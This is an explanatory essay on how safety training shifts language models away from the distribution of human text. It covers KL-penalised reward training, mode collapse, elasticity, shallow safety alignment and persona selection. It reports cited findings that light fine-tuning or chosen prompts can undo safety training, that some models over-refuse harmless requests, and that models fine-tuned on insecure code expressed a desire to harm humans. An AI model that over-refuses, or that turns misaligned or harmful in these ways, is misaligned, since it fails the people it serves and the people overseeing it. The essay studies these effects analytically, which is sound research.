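# Safety calibration of language models and the distribution of human training data

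## How language models learn from human text and how safety training changes them

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers build one in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large collection of human writing, much of it from the web. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant, which answers questions, follows instructions and refuses some requests. Safety training is the part of post-training meant to make outputs harmless.

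Training on human text and safety training both change the same probabilities, and can change them in opposite directions. People write insults, slurs and scams as well as encyclopaedias, so a model that predicts human writing well has to give insults some probability too. Safety training lowers that probability. This is the basis for the claim that developers can make a model safe only by making it less true to human text. If so, users would always lose something through safety calibration, the adjustment of what a model gives or withholds until it meets a chosen standard of safety. Judging the claim requires knowing what each kind of training rewards.

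### Pretraining

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that might come next, and multiplying these along a passage gives the probability of the whole passage. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what people actually wrote, averaged over the corpus. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write it as

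$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\,[-\log \hat p(x)],$$

where $p$ is the distribution of the training text and $\hat p$ is the model's.

Someone on a cycling forum asks which tyres suit a gravel path, and a second poster replies that only an idiot would need to ask. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 60% of the threads in the corpus that open this way continue with an insult in return, 25% with someone ignoring the jibe and recommending a tyre, and 15% with a moderator's warning. A model that assigns exactly these probabilities has an average loss of 0.94 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. A more polite model, which assigns 10%, 45% and 45%, has a loss of 1.70 nats. The difference of 0.76 nats is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the model from the corpus, which is the average extra loss from predicting with the wrong probabilities. It is zero only when the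 two distributions match, so training that lowers the loss moves the polite model back towards the proportions in the corpus.

Kalai and colleagues call this density estimation, and in their account the ideal base model is $\hat p = p$, though reaching it would take a prohibitive amount of data. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* that training by maximum likelihood treats all the data as equally good. The loss has no term for quality, so the jibe counts as much as the tyre recommendation. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, concludes that the pretraining objective is misaligned with what people want as long as the corpus contains text they would prefer a model not to imitate. The probabilities depend on context, however. The 60% applies to threads that have already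 turned nasty, and a base model halfway through an article on gravel would seldom start swearing.

### Three post-training signals

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining but different text. Annotators write prompts and the answers a good assistant would give, and the model learns to predict the answers. For the chat version of Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, collected 27,540 such annotations and set the loss to zero on the prompts, so that the model learned only from the answers. One prompt asked for a brutal roast with swearing, and the annotator declined and suggested constructive feedback instead. Training on these demonstrations does reward the model for matching a distribution, that of the annotators' answers. But the annotators wrote those answers to order and under guidelines, so how often they decline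 to swear has no connection with how often people on forums do.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many such picks to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer a person would choose. The language model then writes answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm raises the probability of those that score well. Korbak shows that the optimum of plain reward maximisation puts all the probability on the single highest-scoring text. Developers therefore subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the model in training and a frozen reference copy. With this penalty, the optimum multiplies the reference model's probabilities by an exponential function of the reward. The penalty limits how far the model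 moves from the reference, but it doesn't reward the model for resembling people. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual pipeline, in which the reference is the model after supervised fine-tuning rather than the base model, so the penalty keeps the model near the annotators' demonstrations.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The reweighting formula gives the best model for a given reward, and they rearranged it to give the reward for which a given model would be best, relative to its reference. A preference pair can then train the language model directly. Each step makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, with a larger update where the model currently ranks the pair the wrong way.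 *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the reference model preserves the KL constraint. At the start of training, when the model and its reference still assign the same probabilities, every pair gets equal weight, whether the rejected answer is something people write daily or almost never.

Preference training does use human frequencies, but they measure how often people choose one answer over another, not how often people write either one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual assumption in both methods, an answer that 70% of raters prefer should score about 0.85 higher than its rival, since ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. Rafailov and colleagues consider this difference desirable because a model should contain the information that half of all people hold some misconception without asserting the misconception in half of its replies. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026)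 make the general point in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* that matching preference signals is a different objective from modelling observed human behaviour.

### The forum thread after post-training

Given the cycling thread, the base model will most likely write the return insult next, perhaps telling the second poster to get off the internet and ride a bike. It may then write posts from a fourth and fifth poster, because forum pages usually contain a series of replies.

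A user might now paste the thread into an assistant and ask for a cutting comeback. Instruction tuning has taught the model to treat the thread as material for a request and to produce one reply. With that training alone, the model may well write the comeback. Safety training is a separate step in which an annotator compares an abusive comeback with a reply that recommends a tyre and asks the second poster to keep things civil, and picks the civil one under the safety guidelines. This makes the comeback less probable and the civil reply more probable, however common comebacks are on real forums.

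The Llama 2 pipeline shows how strongly developers can bias this signal toward safety. Touvron and colleagues asked annotators to write prompts likely to draw unsafe output and then choose the safer of two responses. They excluded every pair in which the annotator chose an unsafe response over a safe one. Of the remaining pairs, 18% contained one safe and one unsafe response, and the rest contained two safe responses or two unsafe ones. The researchers also trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. They used the safety score instead of the helpfulness score for any prompt tagged as risky and any answer whose safety score fell below 0.15.

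Touvron and colleagues also compare an early version of their chat model with the latest one. When asked for a scam email requesting $10,000, the early version wrote a complete plea from a robbed traveller, and the latest version refused. The latest version had also been through several more rounds of general preference training, so the change cannot be attributed to safety training alone. On ToxiGen, a test of how often a model produces toxic language about social groups, toxic outputs fell from 24.60% for the largest base model to 0.01% for its chat version, but this drop likewise reflects post-training as a whole.

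One of Meta's experiments isolated the effect of safety data. Meta kept about 0.9 million helpfulness examples fixed and increased the number of safety examples in steps from none to about 0.1 million. Safety scores rose as the number of safety examples increased. The scores came from Meta's own safety reward model, so they measure how well responses follow Meta's guidelines, which is not quite the same as how harmless they are in general.

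### Terms that are easy to confuse

The usual definitions of helpfulness and harmlessness come from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). A helpful assistant clearly tries to do the task or answer the question, as concisely as it can, and asks for details when it lacks them. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory language, including in subtext, refuses to help with dangerous acts, and takes care with sensitive advice. Askell and colleagues expected the two to conflict whenever a user wants help hurting someone else. Touvron and colleagues give the example of bomb-making instructions, which are helpful but unsafe.

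"Helpful" and "harmless" have no fixed meaning. Askell and colleagues note that what counts as harmful varies across people and cultures. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the researchers mostly let their crowdworkers interpret both terms as they saw fit, whereas Touvron and colleagues wrote guidelines. In practice, "harmless" means whatever a given set of raters rewarded, so safety training may have moved two models away from human text in different directions.

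"Faithful to human text" can mean two things. Distributional fidelity is how closely a model's output probabilities match what people write, say or choose. In the cycling case, a model with distributional fidelity returns the insult about 60% of the time. Source faithfulness is whether a model reports what a particular text says, or states openly where it departs from it. An assistant summarising the thread is faithful if it reports that the second poster called the first an idiot, or mentions that it is leaving out an insult, but not if it writes only that two cyclists exchanged views on tyres.

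A model can have either property without the other. An assistant that would never produce the insult unprompted can still report it word for word. A base model that matches the forum's frequencies perfectly may still summarise badly, because people often do. Models also misreport texts that nobody would find sensitive. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three over ten trials, though there is only one. A garbled summary of an offensive text is therefore weak evidence that safety training caused the error until somebody has checked how the same model summarises a bland text.

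"Calibration" is also ambiguous. Statistical calibration is agreement between the probabilities a model states or assigns and how often the events occur. Askell and colleagues give the example that a model should be right 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence. Pretraining tends to produce this kind of calibration as a by-product. Kalai and colleagues argue that if a base model gave too much total probability to the texts it rates as likely, scaling all those probabilities down by a common factor would lower the loss, so training tends to remove the error. They cite GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Good calibration is a much weaker requirement than distributional fidelity. A model that gave every possible text the same probability would pass Kalai and colleagues' minimal test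 but would be useless for predicting what people write.

Safety calibration concerns which requests a model answers. In *VSCBench*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) took the term "calibration" from work on confidence and applied it to models that take both images and text. They score safe and unsafe requests separately, so a model can't score well on both by refusing everything or answering everything. One of their examples contrasts a question about killing (stopping) a Python process with one about killing a person. *RISA* (2026), a method for adjusting refusals while a model is running, reduces the target to a label for each prompt, 1 for refuse and 0 for answer. Refusing a prompt labelled 0 is over-refusal.

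Models miss this target in both directions. *XSTest* (2023) tested several models on 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. Two versions of Llama 2 refused all the unsafe prompts, but they also refused more of the safe ones than the other models did. A model from the French company Mistral complied with nearly all the safe prompts, but also with most of the unsafe ones. These results don't measure how reliable the models' stated confidence is.

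### The claim as four premises

With the terms apart, the claim that safety training conflicts with learning from human text comes to this:

1. The pretraining corpus contains harmful text.
2. A base model trained on that corpus reproduces such text.
3. Safety training suppresses it.
4. The suppression costs something of value.

Hardly anyone disputes that the training data contains harmful text. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), an early study of toxic output, found non-negligible amounts in web text used for training, though the amount depends heavily on how "harmful" is defined.

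There is reasonable evidence that a model's training text shapes its output. Models trained only on Wikipedia produce less extreme toxicity than models trained on wider web text, and *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) infers from this that toxicity comes from the pretraining data. Wikipedia also differs from other web text in ways other than toxicity, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. Still, the result is what one would expect given the loss function, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that models copy factual errors in a similar way.

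In the third premise, "suppresses" is more accurate than "removes". Anwar and colleagues collect evidence that carefully chosen prompts can bring the unwanted text back, and that a little further fine-tuning can completely undo the safety training. They also cite an analysis in which fine-tuning changed the probabilities of only a small fraction of tokens, mainly those related to safety disclaimers and conversational style.

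An assistant that never returns an insult has in one sense lost something, because it no longer matches a corpus in which people return the insult in 60% of such threads. Whether anyone is worse off depends on what they want the model for. A cyclist who asks about tyres loses nothing. A researcher simulating how forum quarrels escalate is worse off, because the assistant no longer produces the behaviour under study. A moderator who needs an accurate account of a thread is worse off only if the assistant has also stopped reporting the insults in it. A programmer who asks how to kill a Python process and gets a refusal has lost some helpfulness too, but for a reason that has little to do with how often people insult each other online.

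## The view that safe outputs must depart from human text

If a model has learned to produce abuse as often as people do, training it to produce less must move its outputs somewhat away from human text. People who hold this view usually also make the stronger claims that the movement is large, that training moves the model further than safety requires, and that the model tends to move back towards human text afterwards. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, and the mathematics supports some better than others.

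### Early statements of the claim

*RealToxicityPrompts* made an early quantitative case for this view. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, and scored their output with a commercial classifier that estimates the probability that a text is toxic. For every model, the most toxic of 100 unprompted samples scored above 0.5 on average. They then cut 100,000 web sentences in half and gave the models the first halves as prompts. In 25 attempts per prompt, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 88% of the toxic prompts and 48% of the non-toxic ones. The researchers concluded that models need to "unlearn" toxicity and that steering them after pretraining is crucial.

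The 48% is the chance of at least one toxic result in 25 tries, which works out at about 2.6% per try if every prompt is equally risky, and somewhat more on average if some are riskier than others. Many of the non-toxic prompts were harmless only because the sentence was cut off before its toxic part. The researchers drew equal numbers of sentences from four bands of toxicity, so half the sentences scored above 0.5, but only about 22,000 of the prompts did. At least a third of the 77,000 non-toxic prompts must therefore be openings of sentences that were toxic as a whole. On those prompts, a model that produces toxic text is often doing what the human writer did, so the study illustrates the conflict between safety and matching human text better than the phrase "innocuous prompts" suggests.

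*RealToxicityPrompts* wrongly describes one model as trained only on Wikipedia. The model was CTRL, which takes a token naming a type of source, and the token was set to Wikipedia. With that setting, its unprompted samples were much less toxic than those of the other models. Given non-toxic web prompts, it still produced toxic text in 44% of cases, compared with 50% when the token was set to web. The lower toxicity therefore came from context rather than training data, and the web prompts largely removed it.

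The same study tested several remedies on GPT-2. Further pretraining on non-toxic web documents reduced the 48% to 23%, while blocking a list of slurs and swearwords reduced it only to 43%. None of the methods brought it to zero.

In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society* (2021), Irene Solaiman and Christy Dennison of OpenAI first described how a model should respond on sensitive topics, then wrote 80 short texts in that manner and fine-tuned GPT-3 models on them. Toxicity scores fell, and human raters judged the outputs closer to the chosen values. Where most of the corpus disagrees with those values, the model has to depart from it. But the small number of texts needed suggests that GPT-3 could already write in the chosen manner.

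### The smallest departure that safety requires

Reward training with a KL penalty makes it possible to say exactly how far a model has to move. Let $\pi_0$ be the model before training, $\pi$ the model in training, $r(x,y)$ the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, start from the objective, which for a single prompt is

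$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The KL term here is the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_0)$ over the responses that the trained model writes. Both terms are therefore averages over the same responses, and they combine into one:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because its values need not sum to one. Dividing by their sum, $Z(x)$, turns it into one:

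$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The objective then becomes $\beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Training can't change $Z(x)$, which depends only on the starting model and the reward. The divergence is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

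Suppose that the starting model continues a prompt with toxic text 20% of the time, that safe continuations earn a reward of 1 and toxic ones 0, and that $\beta$ is 0.5. The formula multiplies the safe share, 0.8, by $e^2 \approx 7.39$, which gives 5.91, and leaves the toxic share at 0.2. Dividing both by their sum gives 96.7% safe and 3.3% toxic. The cost in KL divergence is

$$0.967\ln\frac{0.967}{0.8} + 0.033\ln\frac{0.033}{0.2} \approx 0.12 \text{ nats}.$$

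*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that, for yes-or-no rewards like this one, this distance from the starting model is the smallest possible for any model with so small a toxic share. Dymetman studies right and wrong answers to problems, but the algebra applies to any label with two values.

A developer may want toxic text gone altogether. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse but may otherwise behave normally. The natural target sets the probability of every cursing response to zero and scales up the rest by a common factor. One can get the same result with no training at all, by discarding each bad sample and drawing again. If the bad responses had a total share $p$, each surviving response becomes $1/(1-p)$ times as probable. The logarithm of that factor is the same for every response, so the average is simply

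$$\mathrm{KL} = -\ln(1-p).$$

The table applies both calculations to prompts of different kinds.

| Toxic share before training | Toxic share after training with β = 0.5 | Cost of that training (nats) | Cost of removing all toxic text (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.6% | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 20% | 3.3% | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| 60% | 16.9% | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 54.9% | 0.41 | 2.30 |

The last row is the best argument for the view. A $\beta$ that removes nearly all toxic text from responses to a mild prompt leaves more than half of it in place on a prompt where people usually respond badly. Reducing the toxic share to 3.3% on that prompt as well would take a $\beta$ of about 0.18 and move the model about 2.1 nats from human text. Removing every toxic response would take 2.30 nats and make the remaining responses ten times as probable as they were, compared with 1.04 times when $p$ is 4%. On such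 prompts, a developer can't make the model safe and also keep it close to human text.

These figures also depend on which text they are averaged over. The pretraining loss is averaged over what people write, so removing toxic text outright makes it infinite however small $p$ is, because the model then gives zero probability to something people write. Real language models seldom assign exactly zero, so in practice the increase in loss is finite but larger than the figures in the table. In the 20% example, averaging over the starting model's text instead of the trained model's raises the figure for the $\beta = 0.5$ training from 0.12 to 0.21 nats.

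If a classifier labels a share $p$ = 4% of web pages toxic, removing those pages from the output of a model that writes pages at random shifts its distribution by $-\ln(1-p)$, or about 0.04 nats. But users send prompts, so the $p$ that matters is the share of bad responses to a particular prompt. That share may be close to zero for a question about boiling eggs and close to one for a thread that has already turned vicious. Page labels are also coarse, because one insult in a long discussion may or may not push the page over the classifier's threshold.

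The unavoidable departure from human text also depends on how toxic responses are spread across prompts. Suppose that 90% of responses are toxic on one prompt in 25, and about 0.4% on all the others. The overall share is still 4%, but removing the toxic responses now requires an average departure of about 0.10 nats, compared with 0.04 when they are spread evenly. That average is still small, but nearly all of it comes from the one prompt in 25, where the departure is large.

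In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) gave 330 harmful instructions to the seven-billion-parameter base versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, Google's family of open models. GPT-4 rated 68.6% of Llama 2's answers and 85.4% of Gemma's as harmful. By the formula, removing those answers requires a departure from the base model of at least 1.2 nats for Llama 2 and 1.9 for Gemma.

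### Narrowing beyond the minimum

A safe model may move further than this. For any model $q$ that never writes toxic text, the total departure splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0) = -\ln(1-p) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{safe}}),$$

where $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ is the starting model with its toxic responses filtered out. The second part is zero if the safe responses keep their old proportions. In the cycling thread, filtering out the 60% of continuations that are insults leaves 62.5% tyre recommendations and 37.5% warnings from a moderator, at a cost of 0.92 nats. A model that always recommends a tyre insults nobody either, but its cost is 1.39 nats. The extra 0.47 nats buys no safety at all.

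GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the usual training objective often demands this sort of narrowing, even with unlimited computing power and perfect optimisation. They compare the probabilities of two responses at the optimum. $Z$ cancels, which leaves

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \ln\frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

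A small difference in reward therefore becomes an exponential difference in probability. With $\beta = 0.001$, which they describe as a common setting, a response that scores 0.1 above an equally likely one ends up more than $10^{43}$ times as probable. Reward models give graded scores, so this also happens between two safe answers. If a reward model gives the tyre recommendation 1, the moderator's warning 0.8 and the insult 0, then with $\beta = 0.05$ the recommendation gets about 99% of the probability. Training nearly eliminates the warning, although it is civil and the raters only mildly preferred the recommendation.

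In their second case, two responses earn the same reward, so the reward term vanishes and the responses keep the probability ratio they had in the starting model, whatever $\beta$ is. GX-Chen and colleagues treat this as a failure too, because a rare good answer stays rare and they want every high-reward response to have a high probability. For distributional fidelity, though, keeping that ratio is ideal, because it gives exactly the filtered model. Their remedy adds reward to good answers that the starting model rarely gives, until all the good answers are equally likely. This makes the model more diverse, but it can also take the model further from human text, because people don't give all good answers equally often. The paper's argument is therefore less of a problem for fidelity than its title suggests.

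Their experiments complicate the theory further. They trained a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for each. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the starting model was already more likely to output. The formula permits a lopsided result if the starting model was lopsided, but it can't explain the runs that settled on 2, so something besides the objective must have affected the outcome. On open-ended chat questions, two standard algorithms barely changed the number of distinct answers, which went from 4.01 for the starting model to 3.96 and 3.88, well within the margin of error.

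Dymetman's explanation for the remaining collapse is that the formula describes the best of all conceivable distributions, but a real network can represent only some of them. To match the filtered model, the network would have to coordinate its probabilities at every point where responses branch, which is far harder than learning to give one acceptable answer every time. As $\beta$ falls, validity counts for more than closeness, so training moves towards the few answers the network can reliably get right.

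Dymetman demonstrates this on the 27 possible sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, where a sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match. The model being trained chooses the last token from the middle one alone, so it can't fully represent the rule. Under strong reward pressure, it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and under more pressure it settled on one of those. The six valid sequences with a different middle token hold about half the probability in the filtered model. Other models of the same simple kind could have come much closer to the filtered model, though with more invalid sequences, but the training objective never selected them. Dymetman presents the extension to real language models as a qualitative prediction, which seems right given how small the example is.

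Other researchers blame other parts of the procedure. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards mode collapse to maximising expected reward. The KL penalty only opposes this pressure, and only when carefully tuned. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) attributes the problem to the direction of the divergence. Ordinary reward training averages over the model's own responses, so it strongly discourages bad text but hardly penalises leaving out good text. Averaging over the target distribution preserves more variety but leaves some probability on low-reward text. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the direction matters much less for a flexible model than people assume.

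If *Whatever Remains Must Be True* is right, developers face a second trade-off beyond the minimum departure from human text. Toxic text is the low-reward text, so a developer who wants safe answers in their human proportions may have to tolerate a few more toxic ones. But none of these mechanisms is specific to safety. Rewarding correct mathematics or pleasant prose narrows a model in the same way, so measured losses of diversity in assistants cannot be attributed to safety training without other evidence.

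### Elasticity

Even a small departure from human text might not last. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, claim that language models have "elasticity", a tendency to revert to what they learned in pretraining when trained further. If so, safety training would move a model away from human text only temporarily.

Ji and colleagues start from the equivalence of prediction and compression. An encoder that uses a model's probabilities needs about $-\log_2 q$ bits to store a text that the model gives probability $q$. A model with a lower loss on a dataset therefore compresses it into a smaller file, and they use the compression rate to measure how well a model has retained the dataset.

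They then treat all of a model's training data as a single archive. Because the model is finite, it can store response probabilities only up to a certain depth in tokens. Up to that depth, a response's probability in the archive is the average of its probabilities in the separate datasets, weighted by dataset size. If the pretraining data is $k$ times as large as the alignment data, the alignment data has a weight of only $1/(k+1)$.

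Finally, they add a small third dataset, representing later fine-tuning, and work out how compression of the first two changes as the third grows. They prove that the compression rate for the alignment data changes about $k$ times as fast as the rate for the pretraining data, up to a constant. With a $k$ of 1,000, a disturbance that barely affects the pretraining data would severely affect alignment. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

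The assumption most at odds with practice is that the archive has no order. Developers train on the web first and on alignment data afterwards, and the later examples have far more influence than their number would suggest. Solaiman and Dennison's 80 texts changed GPT-3, which would be unlikely if only the amount of data mattered. A model so strongly affected by recent training would also respond strongly to later fine-tuning, which could produce the same fragility without any pull from the pretraining data.

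The proof also assumes that the probabilities of responses follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few values are very large and most are small, with the same parameters in every dataset. This assumption lets Ji and colleagues solve the integrals, but they name it as the main limitation of their theory. They defend it with evidence that language is heavy-tailed, but alignment data full of stock refusals is unlikely to have quite the same shape as web data. They also assume that the three datasets are independent, whereas the fine-tuning that worries people directly opposes alignment.

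The paper also has a sign problem. It defines its normalised rate as a constant minus the compression rate, so a higher value should mean better compression, but the text describes a higher value as worse. The theorem is therefore better evidence for the factor of $k$ than for the direction of any change, which has to be judged from the experiments.

The first experiment tests whether it is easier to train a model back towards an earlier state than forward to a later one. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on instructions, truthful answers or safe answers, and saved three checkpoints during training. They then trained earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones, and later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones. Training backwards gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons. The gap was sometimes substantial, such as 0.1666 against 0.2346 for one model on instructions.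 On safe answers it was often tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327. A lower loss may also just mean that the earlier checkpoint's answers are easier to predict.

In the second experiment, they trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on a smaller number of examples of the opposite kind. Models with more of the first training started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster before levelling off. The initial fall was steeper in a model with 7 billion parameters than in one with 0.5 billion, and steeper after 3 trillion tokens of pretraining than after 2 trillion. These consistent trends match what elasticity predicts.

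But Ji and colleagues also ran the film-review experiment in reverse, with negative reviews first and positive ones second, and found the same pattern. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models resist alignment in particular. A base model can write both glowing and hostile reviews, and training it toward either is easy to undo. The scores in these experiments also measure sentiment and safety, rather than how close a model's outputs have come to those of its base version. The results support the practical claim that a modest amount of later training can quickly erode safety training, but they are much weaker evidence that human text draws the model back.

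### How deep the change goes

Qi and colleagues argue more specifically that the fragility arises because safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. They took harmful answers to their 330 instructions and measured how far the chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma diverged from their base models at each token. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. The comparison covers all of post-training, but it should mostly reflect safety training because the texts are harmful answers.

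Llama 2's chat model began its responses to 96.1% of the harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues then had the base model continue from openings like these. Its share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 16.4% with "I cannot" and to 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model had learned from ordinary text that people who begin this way seldom go on to comply. Changing the probability of a few opening words is therefore enough to make a model look safe.

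Qi and colleagues explain why safety training protects the start of a response well but later parts only weakly. Human annotators don't write demonstrations that start out harmful and then turn into a refusal. Reinforcement learning rewards the model only for responses it actually writes, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely writes a harmful opening. Training then has almost no chance to change what would follow one.

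The model has changed a few words and left the rest of what it learned alone, which is close to ideal for fidelity to human text but a defect for safety. When Qi and colleagues added training examples that begin with harmful text and return to a refusal, their models became more robust but also diverged further from the base model deep inside harmful text. This gives some support to the view that safety requires a departure from human text, because robust safety took more than the minimum change. The additional change falls on text that the safe model almost never produces, so it adds very little to a divergence averaged over the model's own responses, though it would matter to a researcher who wants the model to predict how a harmful human text continues.

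A network can change considerably inside even when its outputs change only shallowly. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each weight, a number that training adjusts, contributed to harmful answers and to ordinary tasks. Setting to zero the weights that mattered only for harmful answers, about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the total, made those answers much rarer, even where refusal had failed as a safeguard. Weights that they identified from malware requests also affected hate speech, so different kinds of harm seem to rely partly on the same mechanism. The models kept most of their other abilities, though they followed instructions a little less well and refused more harmless requests.

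Reducing harmful answers impaired general ability more in base models than in the aligned versions of the same models. Orgad and colleagues infer that alignment training concentrates the mechanism for producing harmful answers in a smaller and more separable set of weights. They examined successive checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open model, and found that a separation going beyond refusal appeared only at the direct preference optimisation stage. A Mistral model with instruction tuning but no explicit alignment training did not show this separation.

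This partly answers Qi and colleagues by suggesting that alignment training changes the network more deeply than the first few tokens would indicate. But Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that, without a controlled experiment, it is hard to separate the effect of alignment from the effect of additional training in general. They also agree that refusal blocks access to abilities that remain largely intact, and in their tests further training restored much of the ability they had removed.

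The mechanism for producing harmful text changed in the aligned models. After the weights behind it were removed, the models could still detect harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. At least in these networks, then, writing a kind of human text and understanding it depend on largely different weights.

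## The view that safe behaviour is already present in human text

People who hold the opposing view think that safety training mostly makes a model write like the patient, polite people already found in human text. On cycling forums, some members ignore the jibes and recommend a tyre. Nurses reassure worried parents online, and librarians answer odd questions politely. On this view, a safe model departs from the average of human text but still writes the way some humans write.

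### Selecting a speaker and inventing one

A persona is a kind of speaker or character that a model can imitate. If a corpus comes from many personas, the probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a weighted average over them:

$$\pi_0(y|x) = \sum_k w_k(x)\,p_k(y|x),$$

where $w_k(x)$ is the share of responses to that prompt that come from persona $k$, and $p_k$ describes how that persona responds. Training might change only the shares, which is selection. Or it might make the model write things that are wildly improbable for every persona in the corpus, which is closer to inventing a new speaker.

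Selection has a limited cost. Since $\pi_0$ is never smaller than $w_k\,p_k$, no response can be more than $1/w_k$ times as probable from persona $k$ as it is in the corpus, and therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_k\,\|\,\pi_0) \le \ln(1/w_k).$$

A model that always writes as a persona that makes up 1% of the corpus is at most 4.6 nats from the corpus, however long its responses are. There is no such limit for a model that invents new behaviour. If people give a certain kind of reply one time in a billion, a model that always gives it is at least 20.7 nats away.

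The cycling thread shows how a model can be close to one group but far from the average. Suppose a tenth of the replies come from patient members and the rest from quarrelsome ones. These invented figures add up to the same 60%, 25% and 15% as before.

| | Insult | Tyre recommendation | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarrelsome members (90% of replies) | 66% | 22% | 12% |
| Patient members (10% of replies) | 6% | 52% | 42% |
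| Whole forum | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Trained model | 4% | 55% | 41% |

The trained model is 0.005 nats from the patient members and 0.74 nats from the whole forum, so whether it is faithful to human text depends on whose text it is compared with.

The algebra of reward training can't show whether training selects existing behaviour or invents new behaviour in practice, because a large enough reward can make even a one-in-a-billion reply common. The difference is therefore one of degree, and it takes experiments to find out how far a given model has moved from selection towards invention.

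### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, develop the idea into a general account of AI assistants. The three work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and credit earlier writers with the basic idea. In their account, a model has to learn how people of many kinds, fictional characters and AI systems behave in order to predict how a story or a forum thread continues. Post-training then refines one character, the assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves.

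The formal statement in *The Persona Selection Model* resembles Bayesian updating. Pretraining supplies a distribution over personas, including competing hypotheses that the assistant is helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training example, made up of a prompt and a response, raises the weight of personas that would probably have given that response and lowers the weight of the others.

Suppose five training examples from the forum each recommend a tyre in reply to a jibe. A patient member is 0.52/0.22 ≈ 2.36 times as likely as a quarrelsome one to write each example. By Bayes' rule, the five examples raise the weight of the patient members from 10% to 89%. Recommendations then rise from 25% to 49% of replies, and insults fall from 60% to 13%. Warnings also rise, from 15% to 39%, although none of the examples contained one.

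This account is testable. If training selects personas, rewarding one behaviour should also bring in the other habits of people who behave that way. Marks and colleagues cite several experiments with this pattern. Models fine-tuned to insert security flaws into code also expressed a desire to harm humans, an effect called emergent misalignment. A model trained to use archaic bird names claimed that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late 19th century. When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, the broad misalignment did not appear. This also fits the account, because writing bad code on request is little evidence of a person's character.

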